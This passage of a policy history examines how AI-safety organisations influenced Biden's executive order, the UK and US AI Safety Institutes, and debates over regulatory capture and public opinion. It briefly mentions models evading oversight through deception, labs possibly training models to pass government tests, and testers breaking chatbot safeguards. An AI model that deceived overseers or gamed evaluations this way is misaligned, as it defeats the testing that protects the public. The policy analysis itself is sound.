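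Alstott and the drafters chose the same number, 10²⁶, within six weeks of each other, and his colleagues were reportedly sending the White House text. But they might have chosen it independently, since Alstott described 10²⁶ as several times more than any existing system had used, and anyone who wanted to cover only the next generation of models might have picked the same power of ten. He could also have heard what officials were considering before he testified. The cluster limits differed. A speaker on ChinaTalk's *AI Executive Order* put the order's limit at about 20,000 of Nvidia's best chips, twice Alstott's figure.

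The order's wording also suggests that people in AI safety influenced it. It counted a model as dangerous if it could evade "human control or oversight" through deception, and it required developers to report any tests for self-replication. Few people outside AI safety were writing about these dangers in 2022. However, these concerns could have reached the White House through the labs, because the companies' voluntary commitments of July 2023 already included testing for self-replication.

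Biden based the reporting rules on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry in the name of national defence. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* had argued that the law could have substantial uses in AI. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, thought using it to regulate AI went beyond the president's authority. The idea may have come from CSET, but government lawyers already knew the Act well from the pandemic.

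Other parts of the order had different origins. The rules on foreign cloud customers look like Alstott's first proposal, but they extended an order on malicious hacking dated 19 January 2021, President Trump's last full day in office, so security officials had wanted something similar well before the network's 2023 campaign.

Civil-rights advocates lobbied for much of the rest of the order. Late that summer Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy & Technology, said that she and her allies were trying to keep the White House focused on algorithmic bias. When the order appeared, she said she was "thrilled" and cited its instruction to investigate whether AI tenant screening broke housing law. In *Summary*, written for a privacy group, Williams (2023) welcomed a requirement that agencies review their use of personal information bought from data brokers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian,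 a computer scientist at Brown University, co-wrote the Blueprint that Buchanan described as the order's forerunner. He was also among the harshest critics of Open Philanthropy's network in Politico's October article.

The labour provisions are harder to trace to anyone. Lawfare lists AI's effect on jobs among the order's main subjects, but the drafters' accounts don't explain who included it. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *The Politics of Biden's New AI Order* (2023), thought the order's length was partly an attempt to "paper over" tension between rival factions. If so, the attempt worked for a while, since both the industry and its critics quickly expressed support.

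### Christiano and the American institute

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency with no power to regulate AI. In March 2024 Schumer announced up to $10 million for it, far less than the £100 million that British ministers had given the Taskforce.

Paul Christiano, who was already advising the British Taskforce, joined the American institute's leadership that April. At OpenAI he had helped develop the standard method of training models on human ratings of their answers, and had later started ARC Evals, one of the Taskforce's partners. The Commerce Department stressed this technical record in its notice of his appointment, reproduced in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announces expansion*. Slashdot's headline, *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety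 Institute*, overstated his position, since Elizabeth Kelly was the director.

A month before the announcement, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that staff were threatening to resign. They reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism would damage the agency's objectivity, and one source alleged that officials had rushed the hiring. VentureBeat cited "at least two" anonymous sources with direct knowledge of the situation, but did not say whether they worked at NIST, how many people objected or whether anyone had resigned. Ars Technica's April article on the appointment, which Slashdot quotes, still relied on the same two sources. Some staff may well have objected, but this sourcing is weak evidence of a "revolt".

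Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, the only named expert in the story, called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks that the order required. But he understood why NIST scientists, used to measuring well-defined things, would be nervous about testing for hypothetical dangers.

Evidence of concern in Congress was firmer. In December 2023 members of both parties on the House Science Committee criticised NIST for planning to award research grants connected with the institute without announcing a competition. RAND was one possible recipient.

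Buchanan later told CSIS that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let the institute test models before release because its expertise impressed them, and he gave Christiano as his example. Buchanan was defending his own administration's project, but his account is rare testimony that hiring someone from the network made a practical difference.

### What counts as evidence of effect

Access is easy to document in Washington. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023) shows that two of the three witnesses at the September hearing came from RAND and CSET, both of which Open Philanthropy funded. Mitt Romney, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, said afterwards that the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

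Showing that access had an effect would require wording that passed from a proposal into the order, testimony from the people who drafted it, or a decision that the advice changed. The threshold and the cluster reports are reasonable examples of shared wording, but they don't prove copying. The testimony about drafting comes from RAND's limited admission and Politico's reporting, and the officials who chose what to keep have given a different account. There is almost no evidence that the advice changed a decision. The White House had already obtained safety commitments from the labs in July, so some kind of reporting rule was likely even if RAND had sent no drafts.

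Licensing was the most ambitious policy that the network's experts promoted in Washington. Alstott circulated a draft, Matheny recommended the idea to a House committee, and Blumenthal included it in a legislative framework, but Congress did not pass it and Biden did not order it. The network probably influenced the details of rules that the White House already wanted, but it could not get the White House or Congress to adopt licensing.

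### Why Washington differed from London

Sunak could make AI safety a priority in a single meeting and find a suitable chair. Reed needed agreement from security officials worried about China and Russia, and from economic officials who feared that strict American rules would encourage other countries to restrict American companies. Congress controlled spending and legislation, so the most the president could do alone was issue an executive order. His successor could rescind it, as Trump did in January 2025.

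The network also had stronger rivals. Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher, complained that civil-rights groups had far less money and coordination than Open Philanthropy's grantees. But those groups had a White House document to build on and allies in the president's party. Large technology companies were much richer than both. Lazzaro (2023) reported in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* that five of them spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 23 times Horizon's first grant.

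American officials had also treated AI as a matter of national power before ChatGPT. In October 2022, a month before the chatbot's release, a State Department team commissioned a study of the risks from advanced AI, according to one of the study's authors in GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*. The administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China the same month. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan recalled that a small group of officials had arrived in 2021 convinced that computing power would decide who led in AI. The national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, listened to them while Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine took up most of the government's attention.

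Matheny had brought Buchanan into that White House from CSET, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Georgetown kept paying his salary and the government reimbursed the university, so unlike Horizon's fellows he did not depend on a private donor while in office. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. By his own account, his interest in AI began in 2014 or 2015, before CSET existed, so the think tank's funding cannot explain it.

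The chip controls are still the best American evidence that specialists from a network-funded institute helped to change a major decision, because one of those specialists has described how it happened. The official case for the controls was about nuclear weapons, codebreaking and China's armed forces, so the specialists didn't need to persuade anyone that AI could cause human extinction. They also had this influence before ChatGPT's release and without public alarm about AI.

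## Whether ties to AI companies amounted to capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a state body comes to serve the industry it should oversee. In September 2023, soon after the Taskforce announced its first partners, several researchers warned that British AI policy was moving towards capture. Shared funders, staff and friendships tied the safety network to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose models the Taskforce was preparing to test. These ties are fairly easy to document, but it is much harder to show that they changed what the government did.

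### The critics and the replies

Mhairi Aitken, the Alan Turing Institute researcher who had called existential risk a distraction, objected most to the people ministers were listening to. She said the Taskforce put industry, whose people often also belonged to the EA movement, ahead of civil society and the communities that AI affects. She also thought the word "frontier" helped the companies, because a government that worries about future models has to invite the firms building them.

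Jack Stilgoe, who co-led policy work at the publicly funded research body Responsible AI, worried that "a narrow range of interests" might capture the Taskforce's agenda. He thought alignment research offered a false solution to an imaginary problem. Luke Kemp, who was part of the network as an affiliate of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had reservations about institutes like his sending staff into government, because people so closely tied to the bodies they wanted to regulate could not expect to be trusted as fair regulators or scholars.

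The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, examined the Taskforce's members individually in *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, published in Byline Times. Its best example of ties to AI companies was Matt Clifford. Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders, had invested in Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First, in 2017 and 2022. Clifford was now representing the prime minister in preparations for a summit that Hassabis would attend.

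Other examples were weaker evidence of capture. Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal had received $10 million from Google since 2016, but he had signed the pause letter, which was aimed at labs such as Google's. David Krueger's grants came from EA funders, which tied him to the network but not to a company. The Citizens also reasonably asked whether Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI until 2021, still had a financial interest in the company. The technology department did not answer.

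The critics disagreed about what was wrong. Aitken and Stilgoe thought the network was worried about the wrong thing. Andrea Miotti, head of strategy at the AI safety company Conjecture, shared the network's fear of advanced AI but thought that mixing with the labs had made part of the movement "very subservient to the AI companies". He called this a "real regulatory capture story". Addressing Aitken's complaint would have meant the Taskforce spending less time on catastrophe, while addressing Miotti's would have meant confronting the labs over it.

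Two groups connected these complaints to the distribution of power. The AI Now Institute argued in 2025 that interest in existential risk had helped to "further cement government relationships with the tech industry", since most of the resulting measures were voluntary and led by companies. In *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, a comment on the summit for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Marsh wrote that this could happen without corruption, because technologists naturally find new technology more interesting than dull, immediate harms. He wanted governments to act as a counterweight, and compared the €113 million that technology companies had spent lobbying the EU in a year with the roughly €2 million a year from a leading fund for civil-society work on AI. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) likewise attributed the "outsized resources" of longtermism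 and EA partly to their fit with Silicon Valley's ambitions.

Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, denied that effective altruists worked on behalf of AI firms. He said they had warned about AI before the current labs existed, and that many of the foundation's grantees supported strong regulation that companies opposed. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience shared the critics' concern that companies might dominate the discussion, and said she had been pressing for more independent experts at the summit. The government disputed the movement's influence and pointed to its wide consultation on the March white paper, but this did not address the critics' complaint, which was about a change of policy after the white paper.

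David Sacks later attacked the network for nearly the opposite reason, accusing it of turning Americans against AI. Fortune noted that he had long opposed regulating AI and had close ties to venture capitalists. Criticism from an ally of the industry suggests that the network did not simply serve the industry, but does not prove it, because rules that suit OpenAI may hurt the start-ups that venture capitalists fund.

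### How the ties formed

Many of the ties began as attempts to influence the labs. Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and a director. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains why the foundation funded OpenAI. OpenAI, then a non-profit, had asked about money for safety research. The foundation proposed a larger arrangement, with $10 million a year in general support for three years and a board seat for Holden Karnofsky, who would oversee safety and governance with one other director.

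The foundation received no shares, and it expected the partnership to matter more than the money. It reasoned that if transformative AI came sooner than expected, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It disclosed that Karnofsky lived with Christiano and Dario Amodei, who both worked at OpenAI and were technical advisers to the foundation. The foundation had relied largely on its technical advisers to identify OpenAI and DeepMind as the organisations most worth joining. Few donors disclose so much, but the advice was still not independent.

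Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant was larger than all the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI mainly gained the endorsement of people known for worrying about AI. There is little public evidence of what Karnofsky changed as a director, so it is unclear whether the foundation got the influence it paid for.

EA money was more important to Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Tallinn led a funding round for the company that year, Dustin Moskovitz took part in it, and Sam Bankman-Fried's companies later invested several hundred million dollars.

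People also moved between the institutes and the labs. Allan Dafoe still chaired GovAI's advisory board in 2023 while working at DeepMind. GovAI acknowledged on its website that such dual roles "warrant careful attention to conflicts of interest". Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, advised Elon Musk's company xAI. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, became a founding trustee of the body that helps appoint Anthropic's directors, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Taps Former California Supreme Court Justice for AI Oversight Board*. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025).

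Much of the money went from the network to the labs, whereas in regulatory capture an industry usually pays or flatters the people who oversee it. This funding gave the network some say in how the labs were run. It also gave some of the network's members shares, jobs or friendships that strict regulation might put at risk.

People with shared beliefs could agree even without these interests. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues examined the community's web forums, careers advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They concluded that people interested in EA, existential risk and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future, had merged into one "epistemic community". They imagine a student who reads *Superintelligence*, chooses a career after discussions on a forum, and joins a company to build language models while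 still reading the same forums. Others from the same community go into universities and policy institutes.

Belfield used the term "epistemic community" in 2020 to explain why experts who agree can persuade governments. Ahmed and colleagues, who use the same term, see that unity as a reason to examine the community's claims more carefully, because it mixes moral convictions with claims to knowledge. By their account, an adviser and a lab employee can recommend the same policy without either doing the other a favour. A minister who consults a lab, an institute and a professor may also hear the same opinion from all three. Their study describes how the community forms and spreads its ideas but does not measure how far those ideas changed any policy.

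Outside checks on the community's research would make this less worrying, but they seem to be rare. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked at ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim. He coded the papers alone, and with such a small sample, the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as about a quarter.

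### Hogarth's shares

Ian Hogarth had a conflict of interest because he owned part of a company that the Taskforce would test. The UK government's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* lists four investments within the Taskforce's scope, in Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold the first three and arranged to receive no personal gain from the fourth. He sold the shares at their value in June 2023, when he became chair, so he could not profit from any later rise. He also sold his shares in Faculty, which officials had judged to be outside the Taskforce's scope, although it became a partner that autumn.

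This was expensive for him. "I've got a mortgage, so it wasn't a trivial decision at all," he said. The New York Times put Anthropic's value at about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and reported in May 2026 that it could soon reach $900 billion. That is 225 times as much, though new investors would have diluted any stake he kept.

Hogarth, who chaired the Taskforce, remained a partner at his venture capital firm, Plural. He agreed to stay out of its decisions on companies within the institute's scope, and out of government purchases from companies in which he had a financial interest. These rules addressed his financial conflicts fairly well but could not address friendships or shared beliefs. However, his best-known belief about the labs was that they were racing toward something that might destroy humanity. He had also invested in Conjecture, which employed Miotti, one of the bluntest critics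 of capture.

### The frontier regulation paper

The July 2023 paper *Frontier AI Regulation* is the clearest case of labs and institutes working out policy together. Eight of its 24 authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or the research arm of the AI company Cohere, and a ninth had worked on it as a contractor for OpenAI. Three of the six lead authors were at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The authors included Whittlestone and two of the Taskforce's recruits, Jade Leung and Divya Siddarth.

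Anderljung and colleagues argued that rules for particular uses of AI would miss some of the worst dangers. A model can develop dangerous abilities that nobody expected, its makers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and it can spread quickly through theft or open publication. They wanted governments to help set safety standards and to require developers to report what they were building. They described three ways to enforce the standards, from the mildest to the strictest:

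1. Companies could follow the standards voluntarily and seek certification. The authors thought this would probably not be enough.
2. A supervisory authority could name offenders, fine them or keep them out of the market.
3. Developers could need a government licence before releasing a frontier model widely, and possibly before training one.

As with a new drug, a developer seeking a licence to release a model would first have to show that the model met the standards. A licence to train a model might require protection against theft and a risk assessment before training began. The paper proposed licensing only for the most dangerous activities and said it could be excessive for the models of 2023.

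Critics thought licensing would favour the largest companies, which can afford lawyers and paperwork more easily than small rivals can. Anderljung and colleagues also warned that licences could concentrate power in the companies that held them, and that rules drawn up with industry's expertise could be biased towards industry. They suggested subsidies for smaller developers, independent experts, waiting periods before officials could work for companies they had regulated, and detailed advice from academics and civil society before anyone put the proposals into practice. Senior officials from the technology department also attended when the Centre for Long-Term Resilience presented the paper at Number 10.

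Some people in AI safety thought the paper was too weak. When a reader on the forum LessWrong called its proposals unambitious, Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote it, replied that the world would probably need stricter versions of them. He wrote that papers with many co-authors on a contentious subject often make weaker recommendations, but he thought a broad coalition was worth the compromise. He attributed the weakness to the number of authors rather than to the companies. Still, his reply suggests that labs could influence the network without directing it, because an institute that wants a lab's employees as co-authors has to propose something they will put their names to.

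RAND was not the only possible source of the computing threshold in Biden's executive order. Anderljung and colleagues gave the same figure, 10²⁶ operations, in a footnote to their paper two months before RAND's Jeff Alstott proposed it to senators. They offered it as an estimate of a training run larger than any to date, which could help identify frontier models.

Licensing, the policy that would most clearly have protected the big labs from competition, failed in both countries.

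### The access deal

The agreement to let Britain test the labs' models is better evidence about capture than the paper, because the government and the companies wanted different things and had to bargain. The joint statement the UK government published after the 24 May 2023 meeting does not mention access to models. The three chief executives agreed to work closely with the Taskforce, a commitment that appears in a passage about using AI to improve public services. They also discussed "voluntary actions" the labs were considering to manage risks.

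Sunak used the words "early or priority access" on 12 June. Officials had negotiated that wording with the companies but left the technical details open. According to TIME, a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what the promise meant. It could mean handing over a model's weights, running the model on secure government computers, or simply sending officials a link to a system on the company's own machines.

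A model's weights would have let government researchers study the inside of the model instead of only its answers. The labs refused the government's request for them because the weights were their most valuable property, the labs had spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft, and other governments, including undemocratic ones, would have asked for the same. Officials dropped the request, which they privately admitted had been a mistake. They chose to keep the labs cooperative rather than push them and risk losing access altogether.

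The labs' refusal protected their business, but it was also sensible on safety grounds. Anderljung and colleagues had named theft as one of the main ways a dangerous model could spread, and keeping another copy of a model in Whitehall would have given thieves another target. The companies' interests and the network's advice coincided here, so the outcome cannot show whether the companies or the network persuaded officials.

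The next dispute was about privacy. If AISI tested a model on a company's computers, the company might watch the tests and train the model to pass them. The labs agreed to keep no logs of the tests and not to make individual testers identify themselves. The testers agreed not to type classified information into the models. The labs' promises were a real concession, although the government had to trust them to keep their word.

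At first, companies gave AISI uneven access to their unreleased models. AISI tested Google's Gemini Ultra before its release and found no significant new risks, two people told TIME. But in the spring of 2024, people close to the matter said OpenAI and Meta had not given AISI early access to their next models. Anthropic had reportedly released Claude 3 without giving AISI time to test it first. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called testing before release "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that the American institute was their principal partner. Some people at AISI and one of the labs reportedly disputed this account in private.

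Later that year Anthropic let AISI test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and OpenAI did the same with o1. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release. All three companies whose heads had met Sunak had kept the promise at least once by then, but they had chosen when and on what terms.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but did not release it to the public, because it feared that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. Britain's AISI was the only government body outside the United States to negotiate access for testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. But Anthropic decided who got access, and Britain had no legal right to it.

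| | British government | Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Gained | Tests of some models before release, and warnings it could pass to its security agencies | Skilled testers who report flaws to them, and an outside check they can point to |
| Gave up or went without | Model weights, details of training, and any power to delay a release | Records of the government's tests, and control over what the testers might find |

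The exchange probably made the models somewhat safer. AISI's testers recently broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Xander Davies, who leads the team, told The New York Times that companies try to fix the problems it reports. Everyone who uses the models benefits from that, but the companies also get expert testing at British taxpayers' expense.

### Did the rules favour the labs?

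If the labs had captured British policy, the rules should have placed little burden on them and hindered their competitors. The burden was light, since taking part was voluntary and AISI could not fine anyone or hold back a model. But voluntary testing did nothing to keep new companies out of the market, so only the first part of the prediction holds.

Critics could have called Sunak's decision capture whether he introduced licences, which they could say protected the big labs, or declined to, which they could say spared them. A fairer test is to compare the outcome with what the companies wanted. Sam Altman had asked for licences in May 2023 and did not get them. Sunak also had a Conservative's ordinary reasons for avoiding new laws, with or without pressure from industry.

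The labs' later actions give a better idea of what they wanted. The AI Now Institute pointed out that just 15 months after telling Congress that regulation was "essential", Altman was lobbying against a modest safety law, California's SB 1047. The bill would have required the largest developers to document and review the safety of their most advanced models. OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic first came out against it, then told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain. The governor vetoed the bill. Open Philanthropy had largely funded the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill.

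This episode supports Levine's defence of the network, because when a binding law came close to passing, a leading grantee and a leading lab took opposite sides. It also supports AI Now's low opinion of the companies' promises. But AI Now exaggerated when it said that industry had set many of the standards at the British and American institutes. One of its two examples was an agreement giving the American institute access to Anthropic's models, which concerns who may run tests, not who decides what counts as safe.

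Another weakness of voluntary promises became clear in 2025, when 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without key safety information (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*). Google had promised at a 2024 summit to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. The promise had no legal force, so the lawmakers made their complaint in an open letter from the campaign group PauseAI.

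Aitken was also partly right to fear that present-day harms would lose out. When ministers renamed AISI in February 2025, they said it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to Fortune (2025). But the Labour government wanted growth and security, and it was no more obviously acting for the safety network than for the labs.

### Jobs at Anthropic

Two of the people most responsible for the British turn later took jobs at Anthropic. In September 2025 the committee that advises on former ministers' jobs set the terms on which Sunak could become a paid, part-time senior adviser to the company. He said he would give his pay to a charity he and his wife had founded. He could not lobby the British government for Anthropic or start contact with it on the company's behalf until July 2026, two years after he left office.

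ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) concluded that nobody could reasonably see Sunak's job at Anthropic as a reward. He had made no decision specific to the company and, apart from large events, had met it only once, at the roundtable in May 2023. However, the access deal came out of that meeting. ACOBA also acknowledged that some of his policies could look beneficial to a company such as Anthropic.

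Clifford's move caused more trouble. The Stack reported in *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic* that in 2026 he agreed to lead Anthropic's work with governments outside North America. At first he planned to keep chairing the state research funder ARIA. Anthropic said that he would stay out of any matter involving the company and that ARIA and the business ministry had agreed to this (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*). Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, still saw a "clear conflict of interest". Clifford announced his resignation from ARIA within days. Times Higher Education reported that Onwurah was still waiting for the government to explain what checks it had made.

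The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* noted that nobody has accused Clifford of acting improperly. A job in 2025 or 2026 is poor evidence of a favour in 2023, when Anthropic was a much smaller company and neither man could have known what it would become. The moves matter more for their effect on officials who deal with Anthropic now. These officials can see that it hires people like them, and some may hesitate to antagonise it.

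### Capture or dependence

A captured body adopts the industry's aims, while a dependent body keeps its own aims but needs something the industry can take away. Both may treat companies gently, so they can look alike from outside, but they should act differently when interests clash. A captured institute would stop looking for problems that might embarrass the labs, while a dependent one would keep looking but be careful about how hard it pushed.

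The evidence fits dependence much better than capture. The New York Times reported that AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, which a captured institute would be unlikely to do. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, told TIME that it would ask for model weights again, "more intensely", if it needed them. He also said that AISI wanted to preserve its relationships with the labs, and that this was hard to avoid while everything was voluntary.

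AISI often keeps its results private and does not reveal whether companies acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. No one has produced an example of AISI softening a finding to keep its access, but this secrecy would make one hard for outsiders to discover. Proving capture would require a case in which a company objected and officials then dropped a test, delayed a report or weakened a rule without a good reason.

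The government has also come to need the labs for more than access. In February 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore using the company's Claude models in public services and supporting British start-ups. The agreement also covers joint work with AISI on security risks. A government that hopes a company will improve public services and help the economy grow has more reason to overlook that company's faults, so dependence could turn into capture without anyone intending it.

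A law requiring labs to share information with AISI could reduce that dependence. Before the 2024 election, Labour promised "binding regulation" for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In May 2026, AISI still had no regulatory power, and the labs still did not give its researchers information about how their models were trained.

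## What the quiet strategy had not built

By 2023 the safety network could get a hearing from ministers, White House staff and chief executives. When those people said no, the network had no campaign groups, friendly unions or party factions that could make them reconsider. A lab that withheld a model from AISI risked annoying officials but had little to fear from voters.

By the autumn of 2023, Holly Elmore, who now runs the protest group PauseAI US, was arguing that AI safety had only tried to change institutions from within, which campaigners call the "inside game", and had not put public pressure on them, the "outside game". She thought this was because most people had dismissed AI risk as science fiction until ChatGPT. Now that they took it seriously, she argued, public advocacy had become possible but was badly neglected.

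Elmore's model was the animal welfare movement. The Humane League negotiates with food companies over how they treat animals, but it also holds protests, and more radical groups are ready to do worse. Companies make voluntary promises to avoid that pressure. Elmore expected public pressure to give AI evaluators similar help. ARC Evals had to stay on good terms with the labs or lose access to their systems, whereas a lab facing an angry public might ask to be tested. AISI's experience in early 2024 fits her argument, since labs reportedly gave it uneven access and faced no visible consequences.

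Leicht opposes building a mass movement, but he agrees with Elmore about what was missing. He argues that politicians act on an issue because voters care about it, because their party has adopted it, or because the measure is so minor and obscure that neither party fights over it. In early 2025 he thought AI safety had none of these advantages. Its policies were too contentious for quiet deals between the parties, because opponents could present any limit on AI as lost growth or lost ground to China.

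### Approval without priority

Within two weeks of the pause letter, pollsters were asking Americans whether they supported a pause. YouGov (2023) put the letter's proposal to more than 20,000 people and mentioned the fears of the technology leaders who had signed it. After feedback online, YouGov repeated the question with a smaller sample and three different wordings. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to effective altruism, had people read arguments on both sides before asking them. In May a Reuters/Ipsos poll, which Reason reported, asked about the danger itself.

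| Poll, 2023 | US sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | 20,810 adults | Six-month pause on some AI development, citing technology leaders' fears | 69% support, 13% oppose |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | 1,000 adult citizens, in three groups | The same pause, with no arguments | 57% support, 22% oppose |
| | | With the leaders' fears | 61% support, 19% oppose |
| | | With the fears and the critics' reply | 60% support, 20% oppose |
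| Rethink Priorities, 14 April | 2,444 adults | Pause on AI research, after arguments for and against | 51% support, 25% oppose |
| Reuters/Ipsos, May | 4,415 adults | Could AI threaten the future of civilisation? | 61% said it could |

Only about 330 people saw each of YouGov's three wordings, so the gaps between them could easily be due to chance. All five results on the pause show a majority in favour. In June, Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the extinction-risk statement. Among those who disagreed, the most common reason was that other problems mattered more, and almost a quarter rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction.

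These majorities are less impressive than they look, because agreeing with a pollster takes no effort. Salience, meaning how high an issue ranks among the things voters care about, is a better guide to whether a politician will act. In YouGov's second poll, 46% of people were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race, but AI ranked only fifth of nine possible causes, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). When YouGov asked about human extinction from any cause, only 43% were concerned, fewer than were worried about AI alone, so some of the concern evidently came from hearing AI mentioned.

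AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) drew on about 28 surveys from that year. Most people wanted to slow AI down and supported regulation, with little difference between Democrats and Republicans. But fewer than 1% considered AI the most important political issue. The dangers people thought of most readily were deepfakes, automation and surveillance, well ahead of losing control of AI.

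The gap was still there three years later, just before the midterm elections of November 2026. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) brings together several of that autumn's polls. In September, Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 adults and found that 91% thought AI guardrails were important and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. In an October AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults, 35% counted AI among the issues that mattered most to their vote, compared with 85% for the economy and 69% for health care.

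The 35% may overstate AI's importance, because AP-NORC counted every issue that people considered important. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, Americans name the country's main problem in their own words, and only about 1% mentioned advancing technology in 2026. These questions differ too much to show how much AI's importance to the public has risen since 2023. AI remains well behind the economy on every measure, though. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, health care and the war with Iran as voters' top priorities.

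People seem to care more about AI when it affects their neighbourhood or their job. Quinnipiac found that 72% would oppose an AI data centre in their community, and 30% of registered voters told Gallup that data-centre construction was extremely important to their vote. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. The quiet strategy had no organisation that spoke to people about either concern.

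Most Americans already said in the spring of 2023 that AI called for caution, so the network did not need to persuade them. It lacked a smaller group of people who cared enough about the issue to write to a senator, attend a meeting or change their vote.

### The allies outside Bletchley Park

Many organised groups already cared about AI, and on 30 October 2023 they told Sunak that he had shut them out of his summit. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, announced an open letter with more than 100 signatories. They included

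- the Trades Union Congress (TUC), whose 48 member unions represent 5.5 million British workers, and the American and international union federations;
- Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International and other rights groups;
- Mozilla, the AI Now Institute and people associated with the AI Council, which the Blair and Hague report had wanted to abolish.

The letter called the summit a "closed door event" that paid too much attention to remote existential risks. It argued that for millions of people, harm from AI already meant losing a job because of an algorithm or having a loan application judged by their postcode. Kate Bell of the TUC complained that working people had not been "given a seat at the table".

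According to Verdict, Clifford had announced earlier that month that only 100 people would be invited because the venue was small. The venue's size explains the short guest list but not who was on it. The government chose the guests, so the safety network isn't solely to blame. Officials also consulted more widely before the summit, in roundtables with bodies such as the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute. The letter acknowledged some involvement by civil society but called it "selective and limited".

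The excluded groups proved good at getting attention. Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest*, written by one of the letter's organisers, recorded that the Financial Times was the first to cover the letter and that its arguments then appeared in much of the reporting on the summit. Connected by Data also took 11 members of the public to the AI Fringe, a series of events alongside the summit, where they agreed on seven recommendations. That week Vice President Harris gave a speech in London urging more attention to near-term harms, as these groups had. The excluded groups had the campaigning skills, members and political allies that the safety network lacked.

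The two sides could have formed an alliance without changing their minds about extinction. The letter argued that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". The Center for AI Safety was already backing AI Now's proposal on legal liability. Adam Gleave, founder of the research organisation FAR AI, pointed out that both camps wanted more testing, independent audits and a ban on releasing systems that failed safety criteria. He compared them to environmentalists. Some care most about birds and others about sea levels, but they have far more in common with each other than with oil companies.

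Gleave was one of 17 people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024. Eight of them said the field was too insular. Two of those eight criticised colleagues for dismissing concerns about racism, sexism and concentrated power on the grounds that extinction mattered infinitely more. Interviewees chose which complaints to raise, so more than eight may have thought the field too insular. The sample was not representative, so the proportion cannot be applied to the whole field. Still, all 17 worked in or close to AI safety and had little reason to invent a fault in their own community.

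The insularity extended to research. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the Harvard researcher Naomi Saphra said that until recently, many academics were as suspicious of the field as they would be of someone trying to recruit them to a religion. When Krueger asked safety researchers in 2023 why they avoided the usual academic venues, one common answer was, "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." That saved time, but it meant that few outsiders knew the researchers well enough to defend them.

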